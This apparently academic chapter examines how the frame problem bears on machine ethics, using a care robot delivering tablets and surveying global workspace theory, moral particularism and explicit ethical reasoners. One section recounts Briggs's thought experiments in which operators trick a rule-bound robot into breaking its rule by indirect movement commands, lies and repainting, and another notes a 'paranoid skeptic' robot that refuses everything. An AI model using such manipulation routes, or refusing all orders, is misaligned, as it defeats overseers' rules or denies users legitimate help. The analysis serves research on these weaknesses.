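In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005), Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars propose a more specific mechanism. They argue that Dennett's slow robots give a misleading picture because the robots work through a long list one item at a time. They also ask how relevant information becomes available to a thinking process, rather than how the process itself selects that information.

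Their answer uses Baars's global workspace theory. Many specialist processes run in parallel, each handling, for example, an aspect of perception, language or planning. They compete for access to a limited-capacity workspace. The system broadcasts the winner's information to all the specialists, and the competition starts again. When someone thinks an inkblot looks like an elephant, a process that is always checking for elephant shapes has found one. The person does not have to ask first whether the inkblot is a face or a butterfly.

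The theory also claims that only broadcast information is conscious. Shanahan and Baars cite brain scans in which words activated wide areas of the brain when people consciously saw them, but only visual word areas when people were not conscious of seeing them. These results support the idea of a broadcast, but they do not show that the brain broadcasts what is relevant.

Suppose the care robot has a specialist for each kind of record, and each one rates its own information from 0 to 1. These imagined ratings cover three cycles:

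| Information on offer | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's order | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The tablets are in the second drawer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The patient refused this drug a month ago | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The patient has not eaten since last night | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The nurse joined the ward last week | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the first cycle, the nurse speaks and all the specialists submit their ratings at once. The order has the highest rating, so the robot broadcasts it. Every specialist now has the names of the patient and the drug and can revise its rating. The refusal wins the second cycle, and broadcasting it makes it more important that the nurse is new and may not know about the refusal. Her arrival wins the third cycle, which gives the robot grounds to go back and ask her. A search for the patient and the tablets would have missed the record of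 her arrival.

Broadcasting also makes combinations of facts much faster to test. If each of the robot's ten thousand facts had its own specialist, the robot could broadcast one fact at a time, and all the specialists could test it against their own facts simultaneously. At a millisecond per test, all the pairs would take ten seconds instead of nearly 14 hours, though sets of three would still take hours.

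Shanahan and Baars found a similar saving in programs that look for analogies in any area of knowledge. In the worst case, the running time of a program called ARCS grows with n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored cases and m is the size of the largest, so doubling the number of cases can quadruple the time. Another program, MAC/FAC, compares the current problem with all its stored cases in parallel. Given enough hardware, its running time depends on the size of the cases, not their number.

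Baars and Franklin (2003) describe global workspace theory as a cognitive architecture, and Stan Franklin's LIDA implements it in software. On each cycle, LIDA builds up a picture of the current situation from perception and memory. Small programs called attention codelets pick out parts of that picture, and LIDA broadcasts the most active combination to the rest of the system. The broadcast helps LIDA select an action and learn. Some designs for moral machines build on this cycle.

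### What sets the strength of a bid

Shanahan and Baars conclude that their architecture dissolves the frame problem. It answers the complaint that a mind with access to all its knowledge would take too long to search it. But in the care robot, the refusal won the second cycle only because we gave it a rating of 0.7. At 0.55 it would have lost to the drawer, and the robot would have set off for the trolley. In a footnote, Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance and a central rule could select the highest rating, but they do not explain how a process would arrive at the right one.

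A designer could set the ratings, but then the designer, not the robot, would have decided what is relevant. The robot could learn them from results, but a patient who swallows her tablets in silence gives it no result to learn from. The ratings also have to be comparable across specialist processes. A process that detects wet floors may reliably separate dangerous puddles from harmless ones, but it has no obvious way to determine whether a puddle should be rated higher than a patient's refusal.

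The patient who is saving her tablets presents a further difficulty. A specialist with knowledge about overdoses could respond if the robot broadcast her remark, but the remark has to win a cycle first. Its first rating may be low because its importance lies in a danger that the robot has not yet inferred. Shanahan and Baars acknowledge that a relevant conclusion can follow from stored beliefs that show no sign of it. They set this difficulty aside as a separate issue, since people often miss such conclusions too. That is reasonable in a theory of human thinking, but we would expect a competent nurse to notice the danger in this patient's remark.

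### Emotion as a filter

Emotion might set some of these ratings. The design in Shanahan (2006), *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, includes approximations of emotion, imagination and consciousness.

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa connected emotion with the frame problem in 1987, arguing that emotions save people from paralysis by controlling which features of a situation stand out to them. Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* develops the idea that emotion is nature's solution to the problem, because it quickly and effortlessly focuses attention on what is relevant.

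The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They could still reason about means and ends, but they made bad decisions about their own lives, and sometimes could make none. Damasio proposed that healthy people attach good or bad feelings, which he called somatic markers, to options and outcomes, so that a bad feeling eliminates an option before they spend much time on it. Dylan Evans applied this idea to a search through the consequences of actions. If every step offers ten possibilities, a search four steps deep has 10,000 endings. Feelings that eliminated half the possibilities at each step would leave only 625.

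Ransom accepts that emotion can help in this way once a person knows the context, but she objects that feelings themselves depend on context. A knife is useful when someone is making supper and frightening when someone is threatening you with it. Charles Darwin observed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor beards usually are. A person must recognize what kind of situation she is in before she can have the right feeling about the knife, so the feeling cannot explain how she recognized it.

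Some feelings do seem to come first, as when a rabbit runs from a swooping hawk regardless of what it was doing. Ransom replies that few things have such a fixed meaning for people, and that the frame problem concerns flexible intelligence, not reflexes. Barth, in *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?*, goes further and concludes that nothing context-dependent can play more than a trivial part in a solution. By contrast, *The role of emotions in solving the frame problem* argues that both perceptual and cognitive emotions help explain how people solve it.

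Barth's conclusion seems too strong, because a feeling and a judgement about the context could develop together, each adjusting the other, as the components do in Wheeler's system. But the example of the saved tablets supports Ransom's narrower point. A nurse who hears about them may feel alarmed before she has put the danger into words, but she feels alarmed because she has some grasp of what the remark could mean. Her alarm will keep her attention on the patient, but it does not explain how she connected the remark with an overdose.

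Ransom also notes that Damasio's patients found reasonable solutions to moral and social problems in the laboratory, which suggests that people can solve such problems without somatic markers. This is weaker evidence that people can find the relevant facts without them, because the experimenter has usually already chosen the facts in a laboratory problem, whereas the patients had to find them in their own lives.

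### Acting well without a reason to give

A subsumption robot could have a layer that withdraws the tablets whenever a patient turns her head away. It might treat many patients well, but it would not represent refusal or a patient's right to refuse, so it would be an implicit ethical agent and could not use explicit moral reasoning. It avoids the frame problem by not describing the world, so it has no facts to give as reasons.

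Narayanan makes a related objection to machines with built-in commands not to cause harm. A car that avoids cyclists only because of such a command cannot decide what to do when it must either hit a cyclist or swerve into a mother and child. The designer could add a rule for that case, but the car still would not weigh the two options.

On its own, skill of the kind Dreyfus admired has the same limitation. In his account, Freeman's attractors are not representations, so a robot that relied on them alone might hesitate at the right moment without having a reason it could state. Its supervisors would then have little to question, whereas a nurse who is good at her job but poor at explaining it, and whom many people would trust, can usually learn from a colleague who questions her decision.

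A robot with a planner or a global workspace can give reasons. The care robot could tell the nurse that the patient refused the drug last month, because it has broadcast that fact. It could not mention a fact that was never broadcast, yet its explanation might still sound complete. Emotion could be useful here if the robot treated it as a signal to look further. An uneasy response to the order, perhaps left over from the day of the refusal, could prompt the robot to check the patient's records before delivering the tablets, though it would not be a reason to withhold them.

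## Why moral relevance is especially hard to fix in advance

A care robot delivering tablets to a patient can roughly judge whether a fact is relevant to the errand by whether it affects the tablets' arrival. The patient's refusal to take them doesn't affect their arrival, but it still bears on whether she should have them.

A designer might therefore tell the robot to retrieve refusals before every delivery. This would help, but having the robot count every refusal against giving the drug would be a mistake, because the significance of a refusal depends on other facts.

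### One refusal in five situations

In each row of this table, the robot has the same record that the patient refused the drug, but the other circumstances differ.

| Situation | Further fact | What her "no" counts for |
|---|---|---|
| Standing refusal | She had thought it over and has not changed her mind | A strong reason against giving her the drug |
| Delirium | She had a high fever and took the nurse for her sister | Little or nothing as a decision about treatment, though she may have been frightened |
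| Joke | She said it laughing and swallowed the tablets | Nothing |
| Withdrawal | She later told the night nurse that she would take the drug after all | Nothing any longer |
| Warning sign | While well, she told her doctor that her illness begins with refusing this drug, and asked staff to act on it | A reason in favour of the drug, or at least of calling the doctor |

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy generalised this pattern into the holism of reasons, the view that a fact favouring an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. The humour may be a reason to make the remark, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason either way. If the remark would also be offensive, the humour may no longer count as a reason at all, rather than merely being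 outweighed. A receptive audience enables the humour to count, and an unduly sombre mood makes it a stronger reason to speak.

The same vocabulary fits the patient. Her ability to decide enables her refusal to count, and her later change of mind defeats it. If the drug had once made her sick, that would intensify the refusal's force. The robot therefore has to find both the refusal and the facts that determine its force, which may be stored elsewhere. A search for the patient and the drug would probably return what she told the night nurse, but could easily miss the fever recorded on her temperature chart.

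Some philosophers reply that the reason never changed, because the refusal was only part of it. On their view, the whole reason in the first row is that she refused seriously, was able to decide when she did, and has not taken the refusal back. The other rows lack that whole reason, so no reason counts for an action in one row and against it in another. A. W. Price has raised the worry that reasons this large would seldom recur from one case to the next. The dispute makes no practical difference to the robot, because it has to find out about the fever either way, as part of the reason or as part of the background.

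Holism says that any reason could count differently in some possible case, but certain facts may still count the same way in every case anyone actually meets. Garrett Cullity's contribution to *Particularism and Moral Theory* defends the weaker position that some considerations vary in this way and others never do. A designer could safely fix the force of those that never vary in advance, but a patient's "no" is not one of them.

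### From holism to particularism

Moral particularism is the view that moral judgement does not depend on exceptionless principles, and generalism is the opposing view. Some particularists deny that there are any such principles, while Richard Holton suggested that a principle explains each moral truth but that no finite set of principles explains them all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports that one motive for the view is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles and no principle has won wide agreement. This is weak evidence, because people also disagree for a long time about questions that have answers.

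Holism is the best-known argument for particularism, but it does not lead there by itself. A generalist could cover the table with one principle:

*A patient's refusal counts against giving her a drug if and only if she meant it, was able to decide when she made it, has not withdrawn it, and did not ask staff beforehand to disregard it.*

The force of a refusal changes from row to row, as holism requires, yet the principle gives an exceptionless rule for when a refusal counts against the drug. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two defenders of generalism, find the same structure in Kant. As they read him, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

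Dancy answered that holism would make any such principles "cosmic accidents", true by luck if true at all. That seems wrong about this principle. Its four conditions belong together because each helps to show that the refusal is the patient's own present decision, and that makes the refusal worth respecting.

A better question for the particularist is whether the list of conditions ever ends. The nurse might have asked in a language the patient barely speaks, or the patient's daughter might have pressed her to say no. The generalist can add a fifth and sixth condition, or claim that in these cases the patient did not really mean it. The second option keeps the principle short, but "meant it" now has to cover misunderstanding and family pressure as well as jokes, and a robot needs many more facts to tell whether it applies.

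### What Horgan and Timmons infer from the frame problem

In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons approach the dispute from the side of cognitive science. They argue that exceptionless general principles do not fully capture moral normativity, roughly what people ought to do and what is morally better or worse. They also argue that people can master it all the same. A reconstruction of their reasoning, which draws on Horgan's other work about the mind, has six steps:

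1. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as the manipulation of representations by rules that a programmer could write down.
2. This approach has persistently failed to explain how people take account of what is relevant.
3. People nevertheless take account of a great deal of background information, quickly and mostly well.
4. They therefore probably do it without representing each piece of that information and applying a rule to it.
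5. Moral judgement depends on background information in the same way, so people can be competent at it without exceptionless principles.
6. Human moral competence is then no evidence that such principles exist, and the way relevance works elsewhere suggests that they do not fully capture morality.

Horgan and Timmons say only that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for their view of morality, so the last steps of the argument support that view without proving it.

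The fourth step needs an account of how information can affect a judgement when nothing represents it at the time. Horgan's answer is morphological content. Horgan and Potrč define this in *The epistemic relevance of morphological content* as information that is implicit in the standing structure of a cognitive system, and that the system takes into account automatically, without first making it conscious. They argue that people must rely on it heavily, because background information bears on a belief as a whole and would be intractable to handle piece by piece. Horgan adds in a summary of a talk (Collège de France, 2012) that such information helps to justify and cause a belief, although the person does not explicitly represent it while forming the belief.

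A mechanical coin sorter is a crude example of this. Coins roll along a track, and each one drops through the first slot that is wide enough. The information about coin sizes is in the widths of the slots rather than in a list that the machine uses, so different slots would sort the coins differently.

Horgan and Timmons give a moral example in their book proposal, *Illuminating Reasons*. Nicholas, a professor, is leaving his office to finish an article due the next day when he sees Tom, a student struggling with logic, coming up the stairs before an exam. Nicholas could slip away unseen, but after an instant's hesitation he turns back and unlocks his door. He knows that Tom needs at least a C to graduate and has a job waiting if he does. He also knows that Tom has missed several appointments but is not a manipulator, and that the editors could manage if the article came a day or two late.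 Hardly any of this passes through his mind before he turns back, yet he could state it immediately if asked. Horgan and Timmons compare this to getting a joke, which takes a lot of background knowledge that people don't consciously go through as they laugh.

The example leaves other explanations open. Nicholas's mind may have retrieved and weighed stored representations too fast for him to notice, as a memory system like ACT-R's might. He can tell by introspection that the facts were not conscious, but not whether his mind represented them unconsciously. The argument for morphological content therefore rests mainly on the claim that no system could search its representations fast enough. Samuels, among others, denies that anyone has shown this for classical computation.

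Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt would also question the example, because they think people often invent reasons for a judgement after making it. Horgan and Timmons reply that a person in Nicholas's position experiences his answers as bearing on the justification of what he did. A better test would be to change the background knowledge. If people in his position tend to walk away without stopping to think when they know that the student has already passed, that knowledge influenced their judgement.

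Facts about particular people are also a problem for the idea. Years of teaching could shape a structure that responds well to students in general, but Nicholas learned about Tom's job in a single conversation. If the structure itself takes account of the job, that conversation must have altered it in the right way. Similarly, hearing a refusal once would have to alter the care robot's structure in the right way.

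The argument's weakest step is from moral competence to morality itself. People can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, but grammar may still have rules. McKeever and Ridge use this comparison against particularists who liken moral judgement to perception. It applies here too, because people might judge well without consulting exceptionless principles even if such principles exist. Horgan and Timmons give a good reason to think that moral mastery doesn't require applying such principles, but a much weaker reason to think that none exist.

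*Illuminating Reasons* also disagrees with Dancy. It defends a qualified generalism, on which moral judgement normally involves principles that have exceptions. Nicholas might say that, other things being equal, helping when a student's future is at stake is better than keeping a comparatively unimportant commitment. On this view, such principles have real authority, but no one can replace them with exceptionless ones because their exceptions are too varied.

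### Whether fewer principles means fewer facts

If a generalist could give the robot a short list of principles, one might expect those principles to pick out a short list of relevant facts. The best-known candidate for such principles is W. D. Ross's 1930 list of seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve oneself and avoid doing harm. Each duty always has some weight, but another may outweigh it, and Ross did not try to state exceptionless principles about what to do overall.

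The duty to avoid harm can be stated in one line, but on the tablet errand it makes the patient's empty stomach, her other drugs and the tablets she is saving in a drawer all relevant. Ross's list helps somewhat by giving the robot seven questions to ask before each delivery. But nothing labels the remark about the drawer as relevant to harm, so the robot can connect the two only if it infers that a store of tablets is dangerous.

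In *Particular Reasons*, Berker says that particularists reject the search for basic principles, whether the list is supposed to have seven or 207. The longer list might be easier for someone building a robot to use. A robot told "do not give this drug on an empty stomach" can look up the relevant fact, but a robot told "do no harm" must first work out which facts are relevant.

A more recent proposal is to hedge moral principles so that they allow for exceptions without listing them. Holton reads "lying is wrong" as the claim that if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong. The added words mean that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts at hand. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say instead that lying is wrong in privileged conditions, which may be absent when a murderer is at the door or when players in a game have agreed to deceive each other.

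These clauses resemble the defaults that logicians use for the law of inertia and have the same advantage. The robot can treat a refusal as standing without first proving that there was no fever, no joke and no change of mind. Some philosophers make a similar point about people, who can know that an act is wrong without ruling out every possible exception. But the condition "given the facts at hand" is reliable only if someone has gathered the facts. If the robot has not retrieved the temperature chart, the clause is satisfied, and the robot treats words spoken in delirium as a considered decision.

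McKeever and Ridge make the stronger claim that a wise person can judge reliably in a full range of new situations only if there is a finite number of considerations that can be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters that affect them in regular ways. Critics object that this asks too much of wisdom, which may fail in completely new circumstances.

Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, their account limits the kinds of consideration, not the facts that reveal them. Pressure from a relative could be a single item on their list of defeaters. No such list would mention Thursdays, but the robot might detect the pressure by noticing that the daughter visits on Thursdays and that her mother refuses tablets only on Thursday evenings.

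Absolute prohibitions come closest to solving the problem. The philosopher Ravi Thakral compares the wrongness of torturing babies just for fun with the rule that bishops move diagonally in chess, and suggests that both may hold without exception. Someone who applies this prohibition needs to know little more than what a person is doing and why. A hospital could give its robot a rule that requires even less information, such as never to hand over a drug that is not on the patient's chart. To follow it, the robot has to identify the patient and the drug and read the chart.

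A prohibition can shorten the list of facts only if its terms refer to things the robot can check in a fixed way. "Never deceive a patient" is just as absolute, but a true statement may deceive a patient who will take it to mean something else, so the robot would have to know what she already believes. Briggs makes a related point about a robot with a single rule. The rule about charts avoids this difficulty but is too crude, because a patient who has a sudden allergic reaction may need a drug that isn't on her chart. The hospital may accept this limitation, since the robot can call a nurse.

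A robot also needs more than prohibitions, because one that never left its charging station would obey them all but fail to bring the patient her tablets.

Crude rules still have some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rules outperform expert judgement in much of the research from other fields. Hospitals have good reason to use them, but these rules work on facts that somebody has already selected and recorded.

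### Open principles and open facts

Particularists claim that nobody can list the principles of morality. A separate claim is that nobody can list the facts that applying those principles may depend on. We can call these the claims that principles are open and that facts are open.

Even when moral principles are fixed, the facts relevant to applying them can be open-ended. The simplest form of utilitarianism has one principle, to do whatever produces the most happiness, but anything that affects anyone's happiness may bear on what it requires. Many utilitarians accept that an act has too many and too varied consequences for people to work out in time, and recommend following simpler rules in daily life. A robot given only the utilitarian principle would have the same problem as R1D1, which was still deducing the consequences of its actions when the bomb exploded.

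The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the principle about refusals. Three of its four conditions may sometimes be easy to check. The fourth is that the patient was able to decide, and to establish this the robot might need to know about her fever, a painkiller she had started the night before, or a conversation in which she spoke of her dead husband as if he were in the next room. A broken hearing aid could matter too, because she may have misheard the question. These facts help the robot judge whether the principle's existing conditions are met, without adding new conditions or exceptions. Any piece of knowledge might turn out to be evidence about her state of mind, which is the isotropy that Fodor found in all reasoning about what to believe.

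Particularists can make a similar distinction. Hicks argues in *Particularism Doesn't Flatten* that they need not hold that every feature of a situation can be a moral reason, and that even if they did, they would not have to hold that every feature can be directly relevant. A broken hearing aid has no moral importance of its own, but it matters because it casts doubt on whether the patient refused anything. The list of directly relevant features could therefore be quite short, perhaps harm, consent and a few others, even if the list of indirectly relevant ones were endless.

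Particularism does not spare the robot this search. Tuck (2025), in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, argues that people need no general knowledge of the whole of morality, because they only ever have to decide about the situations they are in and can do so by comparing the reasons there. Dancy likewise recommended that someone worried about bias look again, as hard as possible, at the reasons present in the case. This may be good advice for a person who already has the facts in view, but the conversation about the dead husband took place last night, perhaps with somebody else, and the robot has to find it before comparing it with anything.

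A designer who could list every fact that might matter would not have to settle whether morality has principles. If only twenty yes-or-no facts could ever bear on a delivery, there would be 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a committee with enough time could write a verdict for each. Both particularists and generalists would deny that these verdicts were a set of moral principles, because they would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing, but the robot could still follow them. Even a designer who knew all the right principles would still have to get the robot to look at the temperature chart.

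## Robots with ethical reasoners and the facts they are given

Briggs made much the same point with a robot that has only one principle, which is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot is in a room with several towers in different colours, and it knows which colours belong to whom. Briggs deliberately chose a trivial rule. Any programmer can write a reasoner that applies it perfectly, so if the robot still breaks the rule, the fault must lie in the facts the reasoner receives.

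### One rule and a room full of towers

Suppose the red tower of cans belongs to someone who is absent, and the operator owns all the other towers. When the operator tells the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. But the robot also obeys simple movement commands, so when the operator steers it to face the red tower and says "go straight", it drives into the cans. It has no way to infer that driving forward will destroy the tower, so it detects no conflict with its rule. Dennett's R1 failed in the same way when it pulled the bomb out with the battery.

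The designer can add the missing inference, that going straight destroys a tower directly ahead. But the operator needs to find only one other physically possible consequence that the robot cannot infer. For example, the operator can aim the robot at a green tower with the red one hidden behind it, or at a tower that will topple onto the red one. Every new ability adds consequences that the designer must anticipate. Briggs mentions moving, throwing and repainting. Repainting is especially difficult to handle because this robot identifies owners by colour. If it obeyed an order to paint the red tower green, it could then knock the tower down without detecting a violation.

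If the designers somehow wrote all the necessary inference rules, the robot would have R1D1's problem of drawing too many conclusions before it acts. Briggs imagined an armed robot under enemy attack working through millions of ways its operators might be misusing it. He worried that the prospect of such paralysis would persuade decision-makers to leave out ethical controls.

Ordinary collision avoidance would protect the red tower, but the robot is supposed to knock down the towers its operator owns. It would have to switch avoidance off for those, and would then need to know again which tower might fall on which. The care robot could fail just as easily without any bad intentions on the ward. If a nurse told it to put a cup of tablets on the table by bed four, a rule against giving patients drugs they have refused would stop the robot only if it inferred that patients tend to swallow what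 is left beside them.

### What the operator tells the robot

A robot also gets facts from people, who may be lying or mistaken. In Briggs's story, an operator tries to talk a robot into destroying a red tower, and the designers improve the robot after each failure.

| Robot | What it believes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| GI-1, for "gullible idiot" | Everything the operator says | The operator says its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and it knocks the tower down |
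| GI-2 | Its own sensors before the operator | The operator says the owner has given him the red tower, and it knocks the tower down |
| GI/PS-1, which adds a "paranoid skeptic" | Everything, until it receives an unethical order, and then nothing | The operator cannot trick it, but an honest user who confused two towers cannot explain the mistake, and the robot becomes useless |

GI-2 fails because its sensors cannot detect ownership. They can confirm that the tower is red but not that the owner has kept it, much as no sensor can detect that a patient refused something a month ago.

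The third robot cannot distinguish a malicious order from a careless one. According to Briggs, it would have to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realizes that the command will destroy the tower, and still wants the robot to carry it out. It could check by replying to "go straight" that this would knock over the red tower. An honest operator would probably apologize, but a dishonest one could lie again, and the robot would have to judge the operator's honesty from more of the operator's own statements. Briggs concluded that a moral robot needs to model what people believe and intend, but he did not claim to know how to build one that could. He thought Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac's research on how doctors assess patients who may be lying to obtain painkillers was promising.

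Modelling beliefs makes the relevance problem larger. If a patient tells the care robot that the doctor has doubled her dose, the rule "follow the doctor's instructions" does not help until the robot decides whether to believe her. That decision might depend on whether the doctor has been on the ward today, what the patient told the night nurse about her pain, and whether she has been confused since her fever.

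The story involves imaginary robots and an unusually determined operator, so it cannot show how often a real robot would fail. It does support Briggs's claim that even a perfect ethical reasoner fails when its inputs are wrong. How serious this problem is in practice depends on where real systems get their facts.

### The ethical governor and its guilt variable

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reviews the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics. By most accounts, the first was an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

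The governor is a separate module that intercepts the decisions of the weapon's planner. When the planner proposes lethal force, the governor gathers evidence about the situation in logical form and checks it against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise, it searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralize the target with the least collateral damage.

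Arkin's team openly assumed that a machine could identify targets accurately "despite the fog of war". Their case studies supplied the necessary information from the start, so they could show whether the governor vetoed the right attacks when given the facts, but not whether it would detect that a soldier was trying to surrender.

Arkin also proposed two safeguards against mistakes by the governor. One lets a human operator overrule the governor after entering credentials, which the system saves so that others can later review who was responsible. Briggs noted that this override would also help a robot paralysed by too many inferences. It would not help in the room with the towers, where the operator is the person trying to break the rule.

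The other safeguard is a counter that represents guilt. It goes up whenever the robot learns or infers that it has acted unethically, and the higher it is, the more conservatively the robot behaves. Briggs described this as an alternative that needs less computation than a full self-diagnosis, since the robot becomes more careful without identifying which rule or fact was at fault. He suggested that the counter could also represent the robot's trust in its own moral competence. A similar number for its trust in the operator could determine how much effort it puts into checking for manipulation.

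This would be a sensible way to limit the robot's search for tricks, but the guilt counter rises only when something reveals the violation. If the patient swallows the refused drug without complaint, the counter stays at zero. If the nurse complained afterwards, the counter would rise, but that would not make the care robot check records of refusals and might only make it slower to bring any patient their tablets.

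Shim and Arkin later adapted the governor to health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver can misread them and the relationship may suffer. The governor monitors conversations between patient and caregiver for cues such as raised voices, and intervenes with a remark or a gesture. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system was tested with non-experts. A list of cues is practical for one narrow task, but a caregiver may raise her voice because she is angry or because the patient's hearing aid is broken. To tell these apart, the robot would need a further cue that someone had thought to include.

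### Simulating consequences

A robot can also predict the consequences of an action by simulating it. Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots with a "consequence engine", which simulates each of the robot's possible next actions. It also simulates the people and other robots nearby, using simple assumptions about where they are going. The robot can therefore predict the results of doing nothing, such as a person walking into danger because the robot did not intercept them.

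The engine scores each option with a weighted sum of measures such as how close any human comes to danger, how close the robot itself comes to danger, and how close it gets to its goal. The robot then takes the option with the highest score. In the experiments, other robots played the humans, and the ethical robot could leave its own route to intercept one of them. When two of them were heading for danger at once, the ethical robot sometimes saved one, sometimes both, and sometimes neither. The designers had given it the same kinds of relevant information in every run, so the relevance problem does not explain why it sometimes saved neither.

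Simulation has an advantage over Briggs's list of inference rules. If the simulator includes all the towers and a reasonable model of how they fall, it can predict that the green tower will hit the red one without a special rule for that case. But it predicts only what its designers have modelled. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation is a poor way to detect risks to a person's autonomy, or to privacy within a small group such as a family and its health workers. If the care robot simulated the handover, the simulation would show the patient holding her tablets, but not whether she had agreed to take them.

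The designers also limited the robots' options. Winfield's first version, on small e-puck robots, divided the space into discrete positions and considered every possible action. A later version, on humanoid Nao robots, evaluated only a sample of actions proposed by the robot's ordinary controller. Dennis and Fisher observe that ethical considerations must therefore have been implicit in how the controller chose which actions to propose. If a care robot's controller never proposes asking the nurse, the robot will not ask her, however well it scores its other options.

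Winfield acknowledged these limits in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), where he called his robot an "ethical zombie" because it follows hard-coded rules for minimizing harm and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. He still considered it an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, since it predicts the consequences of its actions and uses rules to choose between them. This is debatable, because Dennis and Fisher, who also count it among explicit systems, say that Moor expects such agents to be able to justify their choices. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper described the robot to Winfield more cautiously, as able to attend to one kind of moral consideration. That seems right, and the robot does not need to work out which kind matters, because its designers have already decided.

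### An arbiter with separate sources of evidence

GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, leaves more of the decisions to ethicists. They judge a set of cases, and the program learns a principle from their judgements. The program compares two actions by scoring each on features such as harm and respect for autonomy, then calculating the differences. For example, the principle might rank one action above another because it is slightly safer for the patient, even though it is much worse for privacy. In one study, a simulated Nao robot used such a principle to choose among six actions, including recharging itself, reminding a patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer. The principle divided all possible comparisons into 13 regions, each with its own verdict. GenEth learns how to weigh ethical features, but in its original form it learned from cases that people had prepared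 by hand.

Dennis and Fisher found this pattern in most of the systems they reviewed. The case studies used either very simple methods of interpreting evidence or an "oracle", a source that gives the system the facts in the form it needs. They considered combining several kinds of evidence a particularly neglected problem.

Dennis and Fisher's own proposal is an ethical arbiter that receives its facts from several evidence modules. Each module is responsible for one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and can use whatever method suits that feature. The robot's control system submits its options, the modules translate what they know about each option into logic or numbers, and the arbiter reasons from the results. Engineers could then verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the modules. Dennis and Fisher had not yet built the system, so they could not measure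 its performance, and they said the architecture did not itself solve any of the problems they had identified.

The division is useful because it separates the two abilities in Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent, identifying ethical information and processing it. It also makes it easier to see that the modules could still fail to find the right facts even if the arbiter were proved to reason correctly.

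In Fodor's terms, the modules are encapsulated, which keeps them fast, but some facts matter only in combination. Suppose the care robot has a consent module that holds the patient's refusal and a staff module that holds the date the nurse joined the ward. The date is relevant to the refusal, but nothing triggers the staff module to share it, and the consent module does not have it. The patient's remark about saving tablets in a drawer might not belong to any module, unless the designers had thought to add one for self-harm.

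Dennis and Fisher recognize that a robot may have to gather more facts before it judges. In their example, a home-support robot whose owner smokes should check that he knows the risks, and then let him smoke. Asking the patient about her refusal would be a similar step.

Gathering facts can also cause harm. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes a robotic vehicle carrying wounded soldiers that receives a call to rescue others behind enemy lines. It could take a detour to find out how strong the enemy is, but that would put its passengers at risk. A care robot faces a milder version of this choice when checking a patient's records would leave her in pain for longer.

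Scheutz describes a similar case, in which a robot looks after a largely immobile person who wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, but the connection is down. Scheutz uses the dilemma to argue that simple rules and utility calculations are not enough, and that robots need to reason with obligations, norms and values as people do. His description states that the medication would do no harm, which would be one of the hardest facts for a real robot to establish. The person might have taken a dose an hour ago from a box that the robot does not know about. In discussions of how to test language models, preparing a case so that the system receives only the relevant facts is called moral packaging. Scheutz explicitly set aside the question of how a robot would perceive that a situation was morally charged.

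### Contexts written in advance

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) deals with consequences that matter more in some situations than in others. Its method attaches a logical condition, such as "it is night", to each context. When the condition is true, the system changes the values it uses in its ethical reasoning.

Their simplest example is a smart home that checks the lights every ten minutes and turns them off if the result has a positive total value. Having the lights off is worth 1 point because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, turning off the lights would leave people in the dark, for a total of −9, so the system leaves them on. It turns them off at night, when the total is 1, and also during the day, because people can see without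 them.

This system would turn off the light on a resident who got up at three in the morning to take a tablet. The paper's larger case study avoids the problem with a separate context for nights when people are awake. A designer had to write that context because the system could not have discovered it.

The agent in the case study can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. The researchers gave it two kinds of ethical reasoner. The utilitarian version turns on the console to quieten noisy children if a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian version, which refuses to use people merely as a means to someone else's end, turns it on only when the parent is wrapping presents, because the children benefit from the presents. The two versions reach different verdicts about television from the same facts, including the designers' assumption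 that children gain nothing from a parent's evening of television.

Dennis and colleagues then used model checking, which automatically examines every possible sequence of events in a model, to prove that with either reasoner, an agent that believes there is a fire will eventually try to evacuate the house. This is a much stronger result than a few successful demonstrations, but it covers only what the agent does once it has that belief. The system assembles the agent's perceptions outside the agent, so the proof would still hold if the smoke alarm failed and the agent never learned about the fire.

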